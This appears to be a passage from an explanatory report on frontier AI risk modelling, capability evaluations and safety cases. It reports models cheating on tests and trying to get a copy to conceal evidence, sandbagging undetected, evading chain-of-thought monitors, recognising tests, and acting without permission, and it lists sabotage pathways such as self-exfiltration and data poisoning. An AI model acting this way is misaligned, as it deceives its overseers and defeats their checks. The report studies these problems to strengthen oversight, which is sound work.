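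A developer now wants to release a model with an uplift of 1.4, which raises the success rate from 2% to 2.8%. With everything else unchanged, the expected number of shutdowns rises by 0.04 to 0.14 a year. The developer's safeguards halve that increase to 0.02, for a total of 0.12. If the tolerated increase is 0.03 a year, the developer can release the model only with the safeguards on.

But suppose the experts who supplied the figure of 1.4 would say only that the true uplift is somewhere between 1 and 2.6.

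| Uplift | Shutdowns a year without safeguards | Shutdowns a year with safeguards | Increase with safeguards | Within the limit of 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | Yes |
| 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.03 | Exactly at the limit |
| 2.6 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.08 | No |

The decision changes at an uplift of 1.6, where the safeguards would have to remove half of the added risk. At 2.6, they would have to remove about 81%. The experts' range therefore doesn't settle whether to release the model. To justify release, the developer needs good evidence that the uplift is below 1.6, but it doesn't need the exact figure.

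The example also assumes that the AI model affects only the success rate. If the model raised the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate by a factor of 1.4 each, expected shutdowns would rise to about 2.7 times their original level (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). Even with safeguards that halved the added risk, the increase would be almost three times the limit. A test that measured only how often attackers succeed would miss most of the increase.

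### SaferAI's cyber risk models

SaferAI, the organisation behind the framework by Campos and colleagues, has tried this with real data and expert estimates. With researchers from RAND, Cisco, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, it built nine models of cybercrime, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states, and include data theft, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. For each scenario, the team estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Multiplying these gives an expected annual loss in dollars.

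The team broke the chance of success down further, using a standard catalogue of 14 types of step in a cyberattack, such as getting into a network and moving through it. It assumed that an attacker must succeed at every step in a scenario, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the one before. Small improvements at each step can therefore make the overall chance much higher. With five steps, an attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the chance at each step is 50%, and nearly 8% of the time if it is 60% (these numbers are also invented).

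For a baseline without useful AI, the team drew on police, government and industry data, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. It then used two benchmarks to connect test scores to these quantities. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or patch. The team asked experts, in effect, how a given quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones.

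The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their reasons in a workshop and then estimated again. Ten quantities at five difficulty levels meant up to 50 sets of estimates per expert for this scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts and had one human expert look through the answers for implausible values. The team then drew repeated random samples from the estimates to get a range of possible losses for each scenario.

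In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four main quantities consistently drove the increase. The estimated risk rose most for amateur phishing, because the simulated experts rated AI as already good at researching victims and writing personal emails. This is plausible, but neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), so the largest estimated increase has little to do with the benchmark scores that were supposed to determine it.

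The two scenarios in which risk fell, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, show how easily the method can mislead. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which alone can lower an average. For quantities such as damage, the team calculates the average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value, and the highest value, then dividing by six. Suppose the most likely damage from an attack is $5 million, in a range from $1 million to $100 million. The average is about $20 million. If an estimator keeps the $5 million but narrows the range to between $3 million and $8 million, the average drops to about $5 million, although nobody has given a reason to think attacks will do less damage.

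The human experts and the experts simulated by Claude can be compared on the one scenario that both groups assessed. For the chances of success at each step, Claude's estimates were on average within 6% of the humans'. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were as much as 70% lower. These differences multiply through the model, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. The eight scenarios that rely on Claude may therefore understate the danger, though nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking it into account.

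Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed attackers have full use of the AI and can get past any safeguards, and that they did not model defenders using AI to respond. They also couldn't model entirely new kinds of attack, since multiplying a baseline of zero by any uplift still gives zero. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and suggest using the estimates to compare and rank risks instead. Even the comparisons are becoming dated, because the study's "current" AI dates from almost a year before OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its Critical level. The hypothetical AI that solves every task is therefore probably the better guide to late 2026.

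### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers can replace some expert guesses with experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model a workflow for making a virus. A randomly chosen 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

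The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference is too small to show that either group did better, since two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

The AI group did better on some other measures. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells tended to do so sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The decision in the invented hospital example flipped at 1.6, which is well inside that range, so eight weeks of laboratory work by 153 people would not have settled it.

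The trial was also too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of doing so. The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates. In a companion survey, outside subject experts and people with strong forecasting records also overestimated completion. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which was almost twice the actual rate for the internet group and about five times the actual rate for the AI group.

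This error may be the most useful finding for someone building a risk model in 2026. It suggests that experts can greatly overestimate what beginners can do in a laboratory, at least where the obstacle is hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users grew less confident over the weeks that the models were helping them.

The 1.4 figure is much harder to reuse. Developers have released several generations of stronger models since August 2025, and people have had more practice using them. The models in the trial often made mistakes when analysing genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make fewer such mistakes. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. A 2026 risk model could use 1.4 as a reference point for mid-2025 models and beginners, but it would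 need an upper limit above 2.6, and the trial provides no basis for deciding how much higher that limit should be.

The completion rates are also an imperfect guide to how a real attacker would do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which made their work easier. But they had only 39 four-hour sessions and could not study at home, while someone determined to cause harm could spend far longer. The trial also can't show how much AI helps trained scientists, who are better placed to notice when a model is wrong. It is therefore relevant to a threshold for help to beginners, such as Anthropic's CB-1, but much less relevant to CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams.

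### Are the numbers false precision?

A sceptic could say that multiplying guesses only produces another guess. In the SaferAI study, human and simulated experts gave estimates that differed more than tenfold for the only scenario both groups assessed. Executives may mistake such an estimate for a measurement when it is expressed as an expected loss in dollars. A company that wants to release a model can also adjust the inputs until the estimate falls below the limit. In the hospital example, lowering the assumed uplift from 1.7 to 1.5 would be enough, and few outsiders could prove that 1.5 was wrong.

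But a developer makes the same guesses when it writes a threshold in words. A decision to require strict safeguards for a model that "significantly" helps beginners, but not for a slightly weaker one, depends on assumptions about how many people would try to cause harm, how skilled they are and how often they would succeed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that misuse assessments routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or inconsistent. It proposes that testers describe the attacker in advance under six headings: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without such a description, two companies can both report "low uplift" even though one assumed a lone student and the other a funded group.

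Numerical estimates also make mistakes easier to find. The forecasters in the biology trial predicted 27% and the result was 5.2%, so they can see how far off they were. If they had predicted "meaningful" help, they could have pointed to the faster progress in the AI group and claimed to be right. Murray and colleagues make the same case for whole risk models. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no change, the model needs correcting.

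That kind of check works for common crimes such as phishing, but hardly at all for rare disasters. If hospital shutdowns rose from 0.10 to 0.12 a year, there would be an average of 1.2 in a decade instead of one, and nobody could detect the difference. For such harms, researchers have to test the individual steps, as Hong and colleagues did, and accept that any estimate of the total risk will rest partly on judgement.

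No single figure from today's risk models should decide a release, a point on which the sceptic and SaferAI's own researchers agree. That isn't a good reason to go back to verbal descriptions, which would leave the uncertainty unstated without removing it. One compromise is a method by Wisakanto and colleagues, described by Murray and colleagues, that sorts likelihood and severity into bands spanning orders of magnitude, so assessors don't have to choose between 1.4 and 1.6. Such bands better reflect how little anyone knows, although a band that wide could hide a doubling of the risk. Developers could also publish the range they used for each quantity and the value at which their decision would change. Critics could then challenge specific assumptions, and developers would find it harder to change those assumptions quietly before the next release.

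## What evidence can show that a model is safe enough?

The risk from a model depends on what it can do and how it will behave. Developers have mostly relied on tests of what models can do, called capability evaluations. These gave some reassurance as long as models failed the tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI can no longer argue that its model Astra is too weak to attack well-defended systems, so it needs evidence that its safeguards work and that the model won't misuse its abilities. That evidence is much harder to get from a test.

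### Getting a model to show its full ability

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks and score the results. In a hacking exercise, they might hide a string of characters in a protected file and check whether the model retrieves it. Success shows that the model can do the task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have lacked a tool, misread the instructions or refused.

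Elicitation means removing these obstacles so that the score reflects the most the model can do. Testers write better prompts, add tools such as a command line, allow more time, and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks. They also need a version that doesn't refuse. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came before Astra. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, and a guide to setting up the software that lets the model use its tools.

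Allowing several attempts can greatly change a test result. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 10% of attempts. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A criminal who can make ten attempts and see when one has worked should expect that 65% chance. Someone who asks for a laboratory procedure ten times can't tell which answer is right, so 10% is closer to that person's chance of success. Testers therefore need to know which attacker they are imitating before they can say how much elicitation is enough.

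Testers can't prove that a model lacks an ability. They can only show that skilled people looked for it with certain tools for a certain time and didn't find it. This result is good evidence that the ability is missing if the model failed even the easy parts of the task, but poor evidence if it nearly succeeded.

### How METR got three results for one model

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. From the results, METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time.

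Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

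METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. When it excluded attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

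An invented example shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Suppose a model attempts ten day-long tasks, solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% if the testers drop the tasks it cheated on. The estimated horizon exceeds a day only at 60%, and the test cannot show by how much because it has no tasks longer than a day. The test is then saturated, meaning that the model does too well for the test to measure further progress.

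Each of the three rules can mislead. Counting a copied answer to a coding task as a success exaggerates the model's engineering ability, because copying doesn't show that the model could have written the code. Counting it as a failure can understate what the model can do, because the model might have managed the task honestly, and finding a hidden flaw in the test environment is itself a skill that matters for cyberattacks. When METR left such attempts out, it lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

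METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This conclusion was probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than a measurement would have been. The scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing, and the trend supports the conclusion only if no sudden jump has occurred, which an evaluation should be able to detect.

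### Models that hold back or recognise the test

Cheating inflates a model's score, but a model can also deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call "sandbagging". This is more dangerous when the test is meant to reveal a harmful ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that Astra could sandbag in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this unprompted. But once a model can do this, a low score supports the claim that it lacks an ability only if there is separate evidence that it was trying to do well.

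Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. Such awareness makes good behaviour during a test less informative, though it doesn't prove that the model would behave differently elsewhere.

If a model completes 100 test runs without misbehaving, testers can be fairly confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below 3%, because a model that misbehaved in 3% of runs would have only about a 5% chance of a clean record (0.97¹⁰⁰). A rate of 3% would still mean 30,000 incidents in a million real tasks. The calculation applies to real tasks only if the model behaves there as it did in the tests. Running 10,000 tests instead of 100 would give a much tighter limit on misbehaviour in tests, but it would not show whether the model behaves the same way in real tasks.

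Testers can make evaluations look more like real work. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding tool. Developers can also monitor actual use, which sometimes reveals problems that tests were not designed to find. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had missed, paused access and built tests based on those failures. Evidence from use is more realistic, but to collect it the developer must accept some of the risk it is trying to measure.

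### Why readable reasoning matters

Frontier models usually work through a difficult problem in written steps, known as the chain of thought, before answering. These steps give testers some information that a score doesn't. For example, a model might write that it appears to be in a test, or that it will look for the answer key because the honest approach isn't working. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It considers a model that writes down its intention to cheat more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

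Developers can easily spoil the evidence in a model's chain of thought by training against it. If an automated grader deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and the grader rewards both equally. METR therefore counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company had refrained from training against the chain of thought. Gizmodo notes that a 2025 paper co-authored by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

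Monitoring a model's written reasoning became less reliable with Astra. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that this decline appeared even in standard tests, which did not encourage the model to evade its monitors. When encouraged to evade them, Astra could sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks without OpenAI's internal monitors detecting it. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, which suggests that evasion may mostly be possible on tasks that need little reasoning.

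OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more often acts as its developers intend. In the Codex simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Fewer flags could mean better behaviour or worse detection. METR had anticipated this problem in June. It found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches and reports a model's small misdeeds would probably catch larger ones too. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to evade the monitors. In some of the reported incidents, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

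Some of Astra's improvement is probably real. OpenAI changed the training data and grading to produce it. Astra also took fewer destructive actions in simulated workplaces, where testers can see actions such as an unauthorised payment without reading the model's reasoning. But the halving of flags is weaker evidence of improvement than it would be if Astra's reasoning were as readable as Sol's.

The decline could continue across the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's "looped Transformer" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more of its work without writing anything down. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting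 organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. In an October reply to three safety researchers it had dismissed, OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability needs an industry-wide commitment (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns.

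On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the industry's first limit on more powerful systems depend on whether developers can reliably monitor them, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It suggested comparing models using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity would avoid some of the problems METR had with Sol, because measuring it doesn't require a supply of long tasks and there is no hidden answer key for the model to find. But it doesn't measure what a model can do with tools, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

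### Claims, arguments and evidence

Developers need a way to combine these imperfect kinds of evidence, such as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It contains a claim, such as "this model can't help a novice make a known biological weapon", evidence, such as test scores and trial results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. If a developer publishes 40 test results without that argument, readers have to guess which results mattered and what score would have changed the decision.

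A claim that a model is safe enough applies to a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes development, which includes training a model and adding safeguards, from deployment, which means releasing it to certain users or giving it real tasks. A model may be safe enough for 50 vetted researchers but not for the public. It may be safe enough to release through a company's own servers, where staff can monitor users and cut off their access, but too dangerous to publish as a file that anyone can download.

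Most arguments for the safety of a frontier model are of three kinds, and developers often combine them.

**The model can't do the harm.** Capability evaluations provide the evidence for this argument. If a model is clearly too weak to do the harm, its intentions and the quality of its safeguards hardly matter. METR relied mainly on this argument for Sol because it thought limited ability was still the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. This argument is the first to fail as models improve, and it has already failed for Astra on cyberattacks.

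**Safeguards prevent the harm.** The model may be able to cause harm, but refusals, monitoring, access limits or containment stop it. Red-teamers test these safeguards against misuse by acting as malicious customers. *Safety Cases*, a guide to the subject, describes a "control evaluation" as an extension of this exercise to misalignment, in which testers have the model itself act as the adversary and check whether the safeguards hold. This argument is very useful because a developer can make it without knowing whether the model is trustworthy. It weakens as models get better at evading monitors, and it would probably fail for a superintelligence, since the testers would have to think of attacks that a much more capable system might use.

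**The model won't try.** One way to support this claim is to show that training rewarded only the intended behaviour. But a model can earn the same rewards while learning a different goal, and act on that goal when circumstances change. Another way is to study the finished model's internal workings closely enough to certify that it is safe, which researchers can't yet do. Greater capability alone doesn't defeat this argument, so it could in principle still hold for superintelligence. However, its evidence is the weakest of the three today, and more capable models weaken it further by recognising tests and controlling what they write. One proposal for helping people judge what they can't check alone is to have AI systems debate each other.

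OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring during training, then more on alignment and controls built into the product as a model gains access to more real systems. This order is sensible, but it makes the weakest kind of evidence most important when the model can reach the most people.

### An example case

Suppose an AI company wants its employees to use a new coding model for three months. It claims that if the model tries to disable the company's monitoring software, the company will block the change before it takes effect. The details and numbers are invented.

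| Premise | Evidence | Assumption | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor sees every action the model takes | Engineers compared a week of server logs with the monitor's records and found no gaps | Employees won't connect the model to unmonitored tools | An action in the server logs that is missing from the monitor's records |
| The monitor flags attempts to disable it | Testers had the model make 200 attempts, and the monitor flagged all of them | The model tried as hard as it would on its own | An attempt that staff discover only by other means |
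| A flag stops the model in time | In 50 drills, the system paused the model before the change took effect | Staff won't switch off the automatic pause because of false alarms | A flagged change that takes effect anyway |
| The model is no more capable than when the testers examined it | Staff locked the model's files after testing | Nobody will find much better ways to use it | A much higher score on the same tests |

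The last column is the most useful because it commits the developer, before anyone uses the model, to what would prove its case wrong. If a gap appears in the logs in week five, the case no longer holds, and the developer must restrict the model or make a new case without first debating whether the gap is important.

Suppose the developer is 95% confident in the first premise, 80% in the second, 90% in the third and 95% in the fourth. The figure of 80% may look low when the monitor caught all 200 attempts, a result that would normally rule out a miss rate above about 1.5%. The doubt comes from the assumption that the model was really trying. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four hold is:

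0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.65

Each premise looks plausible on its own, but if the premises are independent, the whole case has only a 65% chance of being sound. If they aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It can't exceed 80%, the probability of the weakest premise. Longer cases are less likely to hold up. Ten independent premises that are each 95% likely to be true have only about a 60% chance of all being true.

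The 35% figure applies only if the model attempts sabotage. If the developer has separate evidence that the chance of an attempt is 2%, the combined risk is at most 0.02 × 0.35, or 0.7%. Having two kinds of argument helps because both must fail before harm occurs. But they may fail together, since a model that can fool the monitor may also have fooled the people who tested its intentions. If the chance of an attempt is 10% in the situations where the safeguards don't work, the risk is 3.5%, five times higher. Developers who multiply such probabilities should have to explain why the failures are independent.

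A similar dependence appears in work that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, began planning with OpenAI in November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will examine: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If the fourth claim fails, the second and third lose much of their value, because subversion could have occurred without being noticed. Apollo would do well to settle the fourth claim first.

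### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most safety cases concern a finished system, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because models behave in new and unexpected ways at each level of ability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

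The technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should clean their training data and adjust graders to penalise "reward hacking", where a model gets the reward without doing the task properly. They should also track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which a run can't go ahead. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so that models have no incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. Developers should use versions of the model in training to attack their own containment, and keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can alter. These records matter for the safety case as well as for investigations, and logs that a model or an employee could edit are poor evidence for either.

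Under the operational rules described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people would review the case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the training run. The leaders in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. Staff should also be able to trace where a model's outputs have gone, because a misaligned model might have produced training data for another model or graded that model's work.

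OpenAI would investigate the causes of misalignment incidents and disclose them publicly. By 18 November, it listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not employees' or customers' use of the finished model.

A safety case for training is unusually difficult to make because the final model doesn't exist yet. Tests of the previous model may not apply, and the run is meant to create abilities that nobody has measured. At the start, a developer can't convincingly argue that the new model will lack the ability or the tendency to do harm, so it has to argue that the containment would hold even if the model turned out to be more capable and less cooperative than expected. That may be why OpenAI wrote of "continuing" a run. A developer could renew the case at intervals, using tests of the partly trained model, and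 stop training if the evidence no longer supported the case.

### Arguing towards the desired conclusion

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to go ahead. They can look for favourable evidence and stop when they have enough. For Sol, a developer could truthfully have reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours, using a standard method, without mentioning that another way of counting gave more than 270 hours.

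In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their authors would look for dangers instead of reassurance. No frontier model has 30 years of service behind it, so AI developers have less evidence of safety from past use, but also less excuse for assuming that their models are safe.

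Company staff sometimes reach conclusions that are inconvenient for the company. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead without permission. But thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented this as a normal business decision, on the grounds that users would not have liked the model. It would be harder for a company to hold back a model that customers loved but safety staff distrusted.

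David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, blames the culture more than any missing rule. His essay in the Atlantic, as summarised in The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, calls for AI laboratories to work like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. But backups can fail together if they share a weakness, as two aircraft pumps can when they share contaminated fluid. Two monitors that both read a model's chain of thought can both fail when the model learns to leave things out of it.

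OpenAI's guidelines include a partial remedy, a "pre-mortem" in which staff imagine before a run that it has gone wrong and record their dissent. Vetoes help too, though the three leaders OpenAI named to hold them are all senior people at the same company. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. Making leaders answer for safety in their performance reviews could help or backfire, because a leader whose bonus depends on a clean record has a reason to classify an incident as minor. Ideally, a separate team would have the job of refuting the safety case, with full access to the evidence and credit for succeeding.

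Airlines also learn from near misses. thezvi wants the same for AI, so that an attempt by a model would count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. This would be better than counting only the harm that occurs. In the example case, a blocked attempt to disable the monitor would not contradict any of the four premises, and might look like a success for the safeguards. But it would also show that the developer had been wrong to put the chance of an attempt at 2%.

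thezvi's other worry is that developers will list the risks they can think of and treat the list as complete. Even if OpenAI carried out everything in its proposal, he doubts that the result would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The arithmetic supports him. The 65% in the example covers only the four premises that someone thought to write down, and a way of disabling the monitor that nobody had imagined would not lower the figure at all.

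## What did the first risk assessments of frontier developers find?

In summer 2025, Anthropic wrote out its full argument that its models were very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe, and asked METR to look for flaws in it. METR reviewed three more of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 and ran its own assessment at four companies. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk each time, but found the written argument for it weaker in 2026 than in 2025.

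### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

Anthropic's policy at the time would require the company, once a model passed a threshold that none had yet reached, to identify the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for meeting that requirement, and knew of no other frontier developer that had written such an assessment. They focused on Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began, and assessed its "sabotage risk", meaning how likely it was to take misaligned actions on its own that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

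They chose the name "risk report" over "safety case" because they were describing the level of risk they found, not claiming to have met a level fixed in advance. This is candid, but without a fixed level, no finding could have counted as a failure.

The report covers nine pathways that would each create the conditions for a later disaster. The model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide back doors in code for a later model to use, or poison the data that will train its successors. It might copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. In two of the pathways, the model acts outside Anthropic, by sabotaging work at other AI developers or skewing decisions within major governments.

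For each pathway, Anthropic estimated the strength of the factors that made it unlikely. Three claims applied to all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks even when told to, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

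METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft, and ended in late October. METR had the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR was relying on and wanted the company to confirm. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide an ability, and that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought.

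Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning depended partly on the pressure being negligible.

This is the best evidence from the pilot that outside review is useful, since Anthropic seems not to have known the answer until someone asked. But METR learned it only because Anthropic looked again and reported what it found, and a company determined to mislead its reviewers could probably have done so. METR had planned to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by publication. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better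 algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Anthropic had ruled out hidden reasoning only on complex tasks. During training, a model might learn to recognise a test or keep quiet about a motive out of habit, without reasoning in words. Neither chain-of-thought monitoring nor the alignment tests would then reveal the habit. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, in part because its abilities were so limited, but that reason would soon stop applying as models became more capable.

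The exchange improved the report before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Bowman and colleagues also say the exercise led Anthropic to change how it trains its models, with the aim of keeping the models' reasoning faithful and easy to monitor.

### The reviews of 2026

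Anthropic's next sabotage report, in February 2026, concerned Claude Opus 4.6. It dropped the earlier general claim of unreliability on tasks longer than tens of minutes. Instead, it argued that the model's limited abilities to reason opaquely and to carry out complex long-term plans together made ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR was "uncertain" about one of the four general claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

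METR had two major objections. The first was that Anthropic's alignment tests relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and the company had not studied in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. METR knew of some misaligned behaviour, none of it severe, that the tests had missed, and it suspected there was more. The second was that Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do dangerous work on its own was a small survey of its employees, and METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch a new ability as it emerged.

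Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private, and some of the answers are more informative than the report. For example, Anthropic had automatically scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff then did a basic check of those tasks by hand, which substantially reduced METR's concern. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can finish a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

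METR (2026) adds in its summary of the review that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use without a major incident is fair evidence about a released model, but it comes too late to inform decisions about whether to release the model or let employees use it first.

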